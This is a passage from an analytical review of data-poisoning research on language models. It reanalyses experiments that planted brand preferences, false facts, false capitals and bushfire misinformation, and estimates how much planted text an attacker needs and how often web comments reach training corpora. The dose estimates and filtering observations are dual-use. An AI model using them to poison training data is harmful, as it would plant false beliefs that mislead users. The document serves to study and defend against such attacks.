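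Outside medicine, by contrast, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The attack used feedback from users, which developers may collect to train their models further, to plant false news about well-known people and organisations. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still succeeded 73% of the time. The results may differ because the ordinary examples probably had little to do with the false news, whereas Yang and colleagues' clean examples directly opposed the harmful advice.

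## Judging the experiments on brand preferences and false comparisons

The medical experiment counted harmful statements of any kind, whereas two other studies planted particular preferences during pretraining and then tested for them. Zhang and colleagues, whose work first appeared in October 2024 and then at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, taught models to favour one product over another or to get factual comparisons wrong. Graf and colleagues repeated the brand part in 2026 with mostly smaller models and several doses of poison. Neither study held the poison fixed while varying the amount of opposing text, but Graf and colleagues used corpora of very different sizes, so their results bear somewhat on whether the count or the share matters.

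### A hundred comparisons in each model

Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things with a factual difference between them. They picked which product to promote at random, but for the factual comparisons they always promoted the false answer. Their poisoned models trained on claims that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, that Europe is larger than Africa and that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. Each planted document was a short dialogue in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant gives the planted answer.

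The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on general chat and on safe answers to harmful requests. Finally, they applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows the increases only as bars, without exact values, on a chart that ends at 25 percentage points. A clean model should favour a randomly chosen product about half the time, so even after an increase of 25 points, a poisoned model would still favour the rival in a quarter of the comparisons.

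The 0.1% probably covers all 100 comparisons together, because only one of the paper's seven poisoning settings is left for beliefs. The other six are four doses of the gibberish attack and one dose each of two other backdoors. If the poison was split equally, each comparison had about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. At roughly 50 tokens per dialogue, that is 20,000 dialogues per comparison, with each of the 40 training questions appearing about 500 times. A company promoting a single product might therefore need only a hundredth of the 0.1% dose. But the 100 comparisons were similar and may have reinforced one another, in which case one alone would have less effect.

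Every model had the same corpus and poison, so the poison count, corpus share and topic share did not vary, and the experiment cannot show which of them matters. Only model size changed. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for belief manipulation between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and suggest that incomplete training might be the reason. The largest model had only 14 training tokens per parameter, compared with 166 for the smallest.

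All these results are for models after post-training. For the base models, the paper gives only one example of belief manipulation, in which the 7-billion-parameter model recommends HP over Epson for high-volume printing. Without scores for the base models, readers cannot tell how much of the planted preference post-training removed.

### What the false comparisons could reveal about true text

There was probably much more competing evidence for the factual comparisons than for the product comparisons. Web text often gives the height of Everest but rarely compares Citroën's roadside assistance with Renault's, which was one of the planted questions. If true text makes a belief harder to change, the same number of planted dialogues should change the factual answers less.

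Zhang and colleagues report a consistent bias for both kinds of comparison and do not discuss the difference between them. Comparing the two averages could mislead, because a clean model that knows the true answers starts with a low score for the false ones, which leaves more room for poisoning to raise it. But these models may not have known many of the answers, and true text cannot protect a fact that the model did not learn from it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the clean base models scored 21–25%, no better than guessing.

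Comparing individual pairs would be more informative. If the poison was divided evenly, every pair got about the same dose, but Dolma, the public collection the training text came from, covers some pairs far more than others. Someone could count that coverage and check whether the log-likelihood margin moved less for the well-covered pairs. The researchers planned to release all their saved models, so this analysis might not require new training.

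Testing unpoisoned comparisons would also help. All 50 planted factual answers were false, so the models may have learned to get comparisons wrong in general, much as other models learned general lessons about which sources to trust. If the poisoned models also became more likely to claim that a cat weighs more than a horse, some of the measured effect would come from this general tendency rather than from the particular falsehoods planted.

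### Three brand pairs at different doses

For three of the product pairs, Graf and colleagues promoted Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the promoted brand for a stated reason, such as safety or cost. They used 40 for training and 20 for testing.

Each poisoned model trained on text about one brand pair, in one format and at one dose. The formats were a chat transcript with "User" and "Assistant" labels, the same text style with "Q" and "A" labels, and unlabeled plain text. The rest of the training text came from the web portion of Dolma 3, a newer version of the collection that the earlier study used. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same clean chat and safety examples.

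The table shows how many percentage points the preference score rose above that of a clean model of the same size when the poison was written as a chat transcript. Each figure is an average over the three brand pairs. Training token counts are approximate, at 40 per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
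|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The planted texts averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. At the lowest dose, the smallest model therefore trained on about 500 of them, with each of the 40 questions appearing 13 times. At the highest dose, the largest model trained on about a million, with each question appearing roughly 26,000 times. Even the lowest dose was more repetitive than most real campaigns would be, because a large group of commenters would rarely use the same 40 texts.

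It isn't entirely clear what a score measures. The paper describes it as how often a model prefers the promoted brand. But with 20 test questions for each of three pairs, counting wins could give only multiples of 1/60, and many published scores, such as 64.8%, aren't multiples of 1/60. The paper also refers to a "preference probability", so the score may instead reflect how strongly the model prefers each answer. Then a score of 72% could mean that the model narrowly favours the promoted brand on almost every question.

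### Comparing the models by number of planted tokens

At a fixed dose of 0.001%, the effect on base models grows from 3.0 points at 65 million parameters to 11.2 at 1.3 billion. A simple rule based on corpus share would predict no growth. But the number of planted tokens rises 20-fold, from 26,000 to 520,000.

The pattern is clearer when all 15 base-model results are sorted by number of planted tokens, from 26,000 to 52 million. The effects are 3.0, 4.7, 6.5, 9.5, 11.1, 11.2, 16.0, 15.1, 18.6, 17.6, 18.7, 20.1, 19.6, 20.7 and 19.0 points. Although the results span five model sizes and three corpus shares, the effect rises almost steadily, by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in planted tokens, then levels off at around 20 points.

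Matching models by token count alone doesn't show whether corpus share would predict the results just as well. The next table therefore compares each larger model with a smaller one twice, once at a similar token count and once at an equal corpus share. Graf and colleagues did not make this comparison, which is calculated here from the published scores.

| Larger model and dose | Planted tokens | Smaller model | Smaller model's effect at a similar count | Smaller model's effect at the same share | Larger model's effect |
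|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 709 million, 0.001% | 284,000 | 65 million | 9.5 | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 520,000 | 150 million | 16.0 | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| 709 million, 0.01% | 2.84 million | 65 million | 18.6 | 9.5 | 17.6 |
| 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 5.2 million | 150 million | 20.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

The count gives the better prediction in every row. In the first and third rows it is within 2 points, while the share is off by about 8. The count does worst in the second row, where the smaller model had slightly more poison (600,000 tokens against 520,000). By the trend of 8 points per tenfold increase, that difference explains only about half a point of the 4.8-point gap. The larger model's result lies almost midway between the two predictions, as one might expect if some dilution occurred.

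Brand preference also seems to build up gradually, with no sharp threshold, so the number of documents an attacker needs depends on how large a change the attacker wants. By contrast, in the backdoor work by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents had no effect and 250 worked fully. In one of the fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a model learned to answer someone called Michael in German when trained on 500 poisoned examples, but not when trained on 400.

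### Why this is weak evidence for a fixed count

Because model size and corpus size grew together, faster learning in the larger models could have hidden any effect of diluting the poison. For a share rule to fit the results, the 709-million-parameter model would have to respond to a given share of poison about as strongly as the 65-million-parameter model responds to ten times that share. This is plausible, because the relationship that Gu and colleagues found between model size and the rarest facts a model can learn would produce much the same pattern.

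The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern with model size, which counts against this explanation. They increased model size more than 11-fold while keeping the corpus and poison unchanged, so a large benefit from size should have been visible. But they measured the effect only after post-training, and the fine-tuned models in the later study don't follow the base-model pattern either.

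Saturation also hides differences, because seven of the 15 base-model effects lie between 17.6 and 20.7 points, where doubling or halving the poison changes little. The third comparison in the table is still useful, because the smaller model's effect at the same share was only 9.5 points. Even there, unrelated text could have diluted the poison by half without lowering the result by more than a couple of points. The plateau probably comes from repetition, since it begins once each question has appeared about 1,300 times. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, learning levelled off after about 1,000 exposures.

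A larger problem is that the poison may have had almost nothing to compete with. Suppose, for illustration, that one web token in ten million belongs to a passage that argues for Renault over Citroën. At the lowest dose, planted tokens would outnumber those tokens 100 to 1, for a topic share of 99%. At the highest dose, the topic share would be 99.99%. A topic-share rule would then predict nearly the same result for all 15 models. The differences between them would only reflect how well each had learned a claim that almost no training text disputed, much as in a backdoor experiment without a trigger.

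The clean models' scores are consistent with this. Before fine-tuning they ranged from 52% to 55%, so the web text had given them little preference for either brand. A strong preference is harder for an attacker to change. The Boeing and Pfizer comparisons may have had more competing text than the one about French cars. Separate results for each pair might show whether this mattered, but the paper gives only the averages.

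The models may also have learned only to favour whichever brand a question names first. Nothing on the web about cars or aircraft contradicts that habit, so a fixed number of poisoned documents could teach it even if teaching a real brand preference required a certain share of the text on the topic.

To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to train models of the same size on corpora of different sizes. Clarke and colleagues did this in fine-tuning, and their results suggest that whether count or share matters can depend on how many poisoned examples there are. With 1,500 poisoned examples, each run's highest rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500, adding clean examples lowered the rate once the average training batch held fewer than one poisoned example. A count rule could therefore hold for a large campaign to promote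 a brand but fail for a small one.

### What survived fine-tuning

When Graf and colleagues turned their base models into chat models, most of the planted preference disappeared at the highest dose, falling from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. At the lowest dose, the three smaller models kept about 60–66% of the effect, and the two larger ones kept 14–21%.

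None of the three ways of stating the dose explains why larger models kept less of the effect. At 0.1% poison, the largest model was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest, but they made up the same share of the corpus. Their share of the topic should also be about the same, since all the clean text came from one source. If the effect depended on the number of planted tokens, it should be larger in the bigger model, and if it depended on either share, it should be about equal. Instead, it fell by nearly two-thirds. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in poison made no clear difference after fine-tuning, with effects of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points.

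All three effects are differences from the same clean model, which had the lowest score of the five after fine-tuning, so chance could have exaggerated all of them. The poisoned versions scored 53.6–54.6%, hardly more than the clean 709-million-parameter model's 53.5%.

The change from the poison's format to a chat template may explain the fading. A larger model may be better at distinguishing kinds of text, so it could learn that a certain style of web comment favours Boeing without favouring it in a chat. The format results at the 0.1% dose offer some support for this.

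| Parameters | Chat transcript | "Q" and "A" labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

In the base models, all three formats raised the score by 17 to 21 points. After fine-tuning, poison without labels had the largest effect on the two smallest models but no effect on the two largest, where text that looked like a conversation did slightly better. One would expect this if larger models linked the preference to a type of text. But the differences at the larger sizes are under 3 points, so they could easily be noise. If they are real, they are a problem for an attacker, because unlabelled text looks most like an ordinary web comment and is the hardest to filter out.

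Fine-tuning may also have affected larger models more. The researchers used the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, at every size. Developers usually lower it for larger models, so it may have been relatively high for the largest ones. The amount of fine-tuning text is a less likely cause. It was the same for every model and small compared with the 52 billion tokens the largest model had trained on, so it should have overwritten less in that model.

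A habit of choosing the first brand could also have faded. Fine-tuning on varied conversations, in which the first option is often wrong, would tend to weaken it. Larger models might simply lose the habit faster.

Competing evidence is another possible explanation. A larger model learns more from the ordinary text about both brands, and fine-tuning could make it rely on that knowledge instead of a few repeated sentences. But the clean models stayed close to an even split after fine-tuning, so they seem to have had little knowledge that favoured the rival.

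The earlier study makes it harder to conclude that large models are safe. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in models of up to 7 billion parameters even after two stages of post-training. They wrote the poison in five chat formats, which may have taught the models to apply the preference in any conversation. They also used different fine-tuning data and planted about twice as many tokens per comparison as the later study's largest model had at its lowest dose. Any of these differences could help explain the disagreement, but the dose probably can't explain it alone, because the later study's largest model kept only 2.6 points with about 50 times as many tokens per comparison.

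Attackers who can reach the post-training data avoid the problem of fading. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests attacks on the stage where models learn from preferences between answers, including one that aims to make models mention a particular brand or political figure. Across 22 models, larger ones were not always more resistant. The effect rose with the percentage of poisoned data, following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. These attacks used triggers, so they don't show how a brand preference that needs no trigger would behave, but they suggest that size alone doesn't reliably protect a model at that stage.

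Two small tests would help explain why the preference faded. The first would ask the fine-tuned models questions in the format of the poison. If the preference returned, fine-tuning had hidden it without erasing it, and a user whose prompt resembled the planted comments might still get the planted answer. The second would ask the base models questions in ordinary wording that matched none of the planted formats. If the effect was already small with that wording, the 20-point shifts would mostly reflect the test's format matching the poison's, and fine-tuning would have had little to remove.

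## Changing a fact the model has already learned

The brand experiments mixed planted comparisons with ordinary web text in a single training run. Developers also train finished models further, through fine-tuning or continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on new documents. A falsehood introduced at this stage competes with a fact the model already gives correctly. The text that taught the fact may no longer be in the training data, leaving only its effect on the parameters.

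### Why earlier text protects less

A simplified model of training shows how much the order matters. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and P is the probability of the planted one. As before, the margin is the log-probability of the planted answer minus that of the true one. Each training statement then moves the margin as follows:

one planted statement: margin rises by r(1 − P)

one true statement: margin falls by rP

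Here r is a step size that grows with the learning rate. A statement the model already expects barely moves the margin, while a surprising one moves it by almost the full r. If a fraction s of the new statements on the topic are planted, the average change per statement is

s × r(1 − P) − (1 − s) × rP = r(s − P)

The margin stops changing when P equals s, the topic share within the new text. The model's earlier training affects only how long this takes. If the new text contains no true statements on the topic, s is 1 and the planted answer eventually replaces the true one, however well the model had learned the truth.

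Earlier true text also has sharply diminishing returns. After n_t true statements the margin is roughly −log(r × n_t), because each further repetition is less surprising than the last. The planted statements are surprising, so each one undoes nearly a full step, and the number needed to reach even odds is about

n_f ≈ (log(r × n_t) + 1) / r

With r = 0.1, an attacker needs about 79 planted statements to neutralise a fact the model learned from 10,000 true ones, and about 125 to neutralise a fact learned from a million. If the same texts had been mixed together in one long training run, the attacker would have needed 10,000 planted statements for the first fact and a million for the second.

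Real models are more complicated than this calculation assumes. They store many facts in shared parameters, and road distances and maps support the true size of Texas even if no new page states it. The calculation still gives two testable predictions. Well-known facts should need somewhat more poison than obscure ones, though far from proportionally more, and the model's final belief should follow the proportions of true and false statements in the new text.

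### Fifty-two facts and nothing else

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as 1918 and 1922 for the end of the First World War, or 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. The text stated these answers in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing. The researchers made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples false.

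The training text contained only these items, so the poison ratio was both the corpus share and the topic share of the new text. The number of false examples rose with the ratio. Even the lowest ratio, 10%, is thousands of times higher than the corpus shares in the pretraining experiments on medicine.

The table compares the results with the simplified model, which predicts a margin of log(s / (1 − s)). A positive margin favours the planted answer. The third column excludes ambiguous answers, assumed to be 30% of the total, which is near the middle of the reported range. The margins are for the 3-billion-parameter model.

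| False examples | Planted answers | Planted share of clear answers | Average margin | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% | −3 to −4 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% | +1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 55–64% | 79–91% | +4.5 | +2.2 |
| 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% | +7.3 | No limit |

According to the paper's abstract, poisoning of 50–100% flips more than 55% of answers, but in the detailed results this happens only at 90% poisoning and above.

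Both measures roughly track the mixture in the training text. At 50%, written answers leaned slightly towards the truth but the average margin leaned towards the falsehood, so any lasting advantage from prior knowledge was small. Results also differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. If the false examples were concentrated on particular facts, a 10% ratio would also produce about 10% false answers, because the model would have switched completely on those facts.

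With only false examples, the average margin rose from −0.5 at step 100 to +4.8 at step 1,161 and +7.3 at step 11,610. Each step used four examples, so if the facts appeared equally often, the model had trained on about 90 examples of each by step 1,161. Some answers changed much sooner. At step 100, after about eight examples per fact, the 7-billion-parameter model already gave 25 as the product of 5 and 6.

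For a single question, the preference typically stayed the same for a long stretch and then switched quickly. Churina and colleagues infer that false associations remain latent until exposure reaches a critical level. The simplified model has no critical level but produces similar switches, because the margin can climb steadily from −10 to −3 while the probability of the planted answer stays below 5%.

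Model size made little difference to how often the planted answer appeared, though the largest model had the highest rate, 64%. The change was partly tied to language: in Russian tests, correct answers also declined, but the models more often gave an unclear answer instead of the planted one.

### Where in the network the change appears

The researchers traced beliefs through the 36 layers of the 3-billion-parameter model using the logit lens, a technique that converts the internal state after each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. At poison ratios of 50% and above, the shift towards planted answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. For example, after training on claims that the tiger is the fastest animal, the model still favoured the cheetah until layer 26, then strongly favoured the tiger.

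There is only weak evidence that the true fact survives in the earlier layers and the poison overrides it only at the end. Averaged over all questions, the middle layers favoured neither answer by much, but this may only mean that the lens can't decode an answer there yet. On the zebra question, the answer flipped to "okapi" as early as layer 9.

A second test, activation patching, replaced the poisoned model's internal state at the end of the question with a clean model's, one layer at a time. This restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of flipped cases and worked best in layers near the output. But the clean model's state in those layers already contains its nearly finished answer, so copying it should help wherever the fact is stored. Patching helped less when the poisoned model favoured the falsehood more strongly.

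The paper's figures for the 3-billion-parameter model don't support its claim that poisoned training lowered commonsense scores on HellaSwag much more than clean training did. Scores fell by 0.15 to 0.17 in the later stages of clean training, while the worst scores in the four poisoned runs were 0.17 to 0.18 below the original. Most of the drop probably came from training for thousands of steps on a very narrow set of text.

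### Popular and obscure subjects

Churina and colleagues report that common facts shifted more than specialised ones. If earlier true text protects a belief, well-covered facts should be harder to change. However, the study did not count the training text about each fact, and its examples are mixed. The question about the rubber disc in hockey, which the poisoned text called a ball, was among the most affected, while the cheetah question was among the least affected in most runs.

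In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) compared ten pairs of related subjects, each with one popular and one obscure member, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They took genuine articles about each subject and changed one detail throughout, such as a date, place or person. For example, they moved Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1990. They then produced shorter, longer and reworded versions of the altered articles, turned them into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and other models on up to 250 of them.

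With 200 poisoned samples, the error rate on the altered detail rose by 34.9 percentage points for popular subjects and 53.6 for obscure ones. Obscure subjects needed about 40% fewer samples for the same damage.

Popular facts were therefore more resistant, but not by much. Obscure subjects needed 40% fewer samples, so popular ones needed about 1.7 times as many, yet the web almost certainly contains far more than 1.7 times as much text about Nvidia as about Lattice. The simplified model predicts roughly this result for knowledge acquired earlier. If all the true text from pretraining still counted in proportion to its volume, 200 samples should have had almost no effect on Nvidia.

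Peng and colleagues measured popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which only roughly reflect how often a subject appears in training text. They also counted any wrong answer as an error, so the scores include cases where fine-tuning disrupted a weakly learned fact without teaching the model the planted one.

The researchers also mixed the poison with ordinary Wikipedia text, at 49 or 99 clean samples for each poisoned one. The gap between popular and obscure subjects remained, which they present as evidence that the attack is robust, but the effects shrank. At 99-to-1 dilution, the rise stayed below about 25 points for popular subjects and 40 for obscure ones, judging by the scales of the paper's charts. The clean text was not chosen to contradict the poison, so neither a pure count rule nor a pure topic-share rule predicts this decline. The result adds to the evidence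 that unrelated text can weaken what a model learns from a fixed number of documents.

Articles that repeated the same planted detail did more damage than articles with random errors in several places, consistent with the earlier results on false rules and random mistakes. At 99-to-1 dilution, the repeated detail's effect was 33% larger on popular subjects and 65% larger on obscure ones.

Poisoning Nvidia together with AMD, a well-known related company, caused 26% more damage than poisoning Nvidia alone. Poisoning Nvidia also raised errors about AMD by about 15 points, whereas attacks on obscure subjects barely spread to related ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that links to related concepts help keep popular facts stable. If so, an attacker could weaken a famous fact by poisoning related concepts too.

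Larger models resisted better in this study. The rise in errors was 37% larger in the smaller models than in the larger ones for popular subjects, and 64% larger for obscure ones. Churina and colleagues found no such benefit from size, but they updated all the parameters. Peng and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. They used the same matrix rank for every model, so the added matrices were a smaller share of a model with 70 billion parameters than of one with 8 billion.

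How plausible a claim sounds also matters, regardless of how often people have discussed it. A model starts out further from believing an implausible claim, which would explain why such claims needed more documents in *Believe It or Not*. Knowledge that contradicts the new claim can also survive the training and affect some tasks more than others, as it did with that study's false law of gravity.

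### True and false capitals in the same training text

Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals with sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, they kept true statements in the mixture, 465 for each of 43 countries, so the topic share can be calculated exactly. For 11 of those countries, they added between 100 and 1,000 false statements. A matched clean model received the same number of extra true statements instead.

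At a dose of 500, for example, the topic share is 500 / (500 + 465), or 52%. The table lists the shares beside the average preference for the false capital. This preference is the false capital's probability divided by the combined probability of the false and true capitals, adjusted for the number of tokens. The paper gives exact averages only for the lowest and highest dose at each size.

| False statements per country | Topic share | Preference, 0.5 billion parameters | Preference, 1.5 billion parameters |
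|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.17 | Not tested |
| 250 | 35% | Shown only on a chart | Not tested |
| 500 | 52% | Shown only on a chart | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The smaller model's preference for the false capitals almost equals the topic share at the lowest dose and is slightly below it at the highest. The larger model's preference is about 10 points below the topic share at both doses. In clean models of the larger size, the preference for the false capitals was below 0.003, so the planted text overcame nearly all of a very strong prior belief.

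In separate models trained for the game described below, 15 of 33 cases at each size still favoured the true capital at a dose of 500, and none did at 1,000. A pairwise test would show much the same sudden drop if preferences simply followed the mixture, because the false capital's share rises from 52%, which is close to a tie, to 68%, which is a clear win.

Those 33 cases show that the verdict can be a poor measure of how far poisoning moved the margin. In the smaller clean model, the average margin was −18.4 for the facts that later kept the true answer and −16.4 for those that didn't. In the poisoned model, the averages were −0.15 and +0.30. The model had lost nearly all its original preference for the truth in both groups, which ended on opposite sides of a tie. The simplified model predicts a margin of log(500/465), or +0.07, whatever the starting point.

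These results fit the topic-share hypothesis well if the share is of the new text rather than of everything the model has ever trained on. They can't establish it, because Tian and Rizoiu did not vary the true text in this comparison, so the count, both shares and the length of training all rose together.

The doses are also hard to apply to other attacks. Each statement appeared three times in training, and at a dose of 1,000, false sentences made up 35% of all tokens. Churina and colleagues used a learning rate 20 to 33 times the one used here, and in the simplified model a larger step size reduces the number of statements required. An attacker who publishes pages on the web cannot control the learning rate.

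### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu mainly wanted to know whether a model that gives a false capital also acts on it. They tested this with a game that never appeared in training. Each board has the true capital, the planted one and six other cities. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed program picks the city that agrees with the most answers. The researchers chose the groups of four so that, for any two cities, exactly four of the seven questions include one but not the other. As a result, one wrong answer cannot change which city the program picks.

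The next table shows the results at a dose of 1,000, averaged over five seeds. The second column shows how often the poisoned model preferred the planted capital when tested directly.

| Model | Planted capital preferred directly | Planted city chosen, clean | Planted city chosen, poisoned | True city chosen, clean | True city chosen, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
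| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Direct tests suggest that the attack almost completely succeeded, but the planted city's share of game choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from the program's error correction. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answers matched the planted capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for clean models. If four such answers were independent, at least three would match the planted capital 21% of the time after poisoning and 6–7%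 of the time without it. These rates are close to the game results.

Most of the drop, from 100% to 42%, therefore happened before the program combined any answers. The planted sentences taught the model to complete "The capital of France is", but they had much less effect on its answers to a question about groups of cities. The original knowledge seems to have kept more influence where the prompt looked unlike the planted sentences.

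The poison also caused errors with no obvious link to the planted city. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the planted city rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the planted one, the closest match can be a third city. At a dose of 500, facts that passed the direct test still accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's choice changed from the true city to the planted one.

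Two extra runs removed the true statements about the target countries, raising the topic share at a dose of 1,000 from 68% to 100%. If topic share drives the effect, this should have produced more planted choices. Instead, after allowing for ordinary disagreement between clean models, the shift from true to planted choices fell from about 9–11 points to 4.2 in the smaller model and from about 3 to 1.5 in the larger. However, each run used a single seed, and the game measures the belief only indirectly.

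Another test shows that a model can keep correct knowledge alongside a planted fact. When the researchers asked one poisoned model only for Chile's currency, it answered with the Chilean peso, but when they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the currency as the euro. Only four prompts met the researchers' conditions for a clean comparison, so the test shows that this effect can happen, but not how common it is.

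### A false story that outlasted its number

Most misinformation is more complex than an invented capital. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported taking legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu further trained a small model on text in which 100 passages from these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. The paper's main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix describes it as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained control models on corrected versions of the posts or neutral background text.

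The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the planted figure of 183 arrests, while others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of them.

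To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately.

| Number in the passages | Wording | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Alleged charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Alleged charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |

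Each row rests on only 12 answers, but there is a clear separation: the model learned the story from the wording and the number from the figure given. In a calculation of topic share, one page can therefore support the truth on one point and the falsehood on another. An article that gives the correct figure of 24 but calls them arson arrests would count as true text for the number and as planted text for the story.

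The model gave the exact number less often after further training. Between two checkpoints, replies of 183 to questions about the number of charges fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, and most became 133. The researchers also compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure. Wrong results on this measure rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The control with neutral text had 68 wrong results out of 96, so poor knowledge of the subject explains much of the error rate. The false posts added about 19 percentage points.

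The model had little reliable knowledge of this claim to begin with. No final model gave the correct figure of 24, and even those trained on corrected posts often gave 14. In one run with only 25 false passages, 6 of 12 answers still claimed arson arrests, as many as in a typical run with 100. A single run can't establish how the effect depends on the number of false passages, but this one is consistent with a poorly covered claim needing very few.

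### Correct answers after wrong training

Stopping the false text was not enough to remove a planted fact. In one set of Qwen runs, Tian and Rizoiu continued training for 2,048 updates on geography statements that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the planted capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In the simplified model, too, only text relevant to the claim changes the margin.

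Training on the true statements quickly restored direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the model had been poisoned. In one experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, false statements had replaced all the true ones about the target countries. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons but chose the true city on only 10.8% of game boards, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models that went through the same correction did so on 88.4%.

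Correction had not simply hidden the planted capitals. The corrected models chose the planted city on only 25 of 825 boards, and their answers to the group questions were close to random. Before correction, they had scored 81.1–93.5% in the game. Poisoning followed by correction had damaged their ability to answer this kind of question, including questions where the true and planted capitals were in the same group, so the belief made no difference.

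The result held in all three runs, but it may be specific to this model and training recipe. The researchers tried nine combinations of models and facts. In six, the clean models could not play the game well enough to continue. In two of the others, some clean models also lost the ability to play after further training, so the researchers could not attribute the loss to poisoning.

Correction did far less damage when the true statements had remained alongside the false ones during poisoning. Direct preference for the true capital returned to 98.8%, and game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The retained true text may not explain this, because the two experiments also differed in their target facts and scoring precision.

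Even here, correction did not completely remove the falsehood's effect. The typical margin for the true capital was 4.5 to 5.1 in the corrected models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in clean models after the same training. When explicitly told to use the planted capital in the game, the corrected models chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the clean models on 72. Planting the same falsehood again would probably take fewer statements than the first time, because the margin to overcome is much smaller.

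## Estimating how much planted text reaches a training corpus

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researchers put the planted text straight into the training data. Someone who can only publish on the web can't do that. A crawler has to fetch the page, the developer's software has to extract the planted words from it, and the developer's filters have to let them through. To apply an experimental dose to this situation, one has to estimate how much text that person would need to publish for the dose to reach the corpus.

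### From a web comment to a training document

Graf and colleagues made this calculation for public comments, such as those readers leave under blog posts. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(include) = P(page accepts outside content) × P(captured by crawl and extraction) × P(survives filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the previous stage. The result is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page puts a planted document in the corpus.

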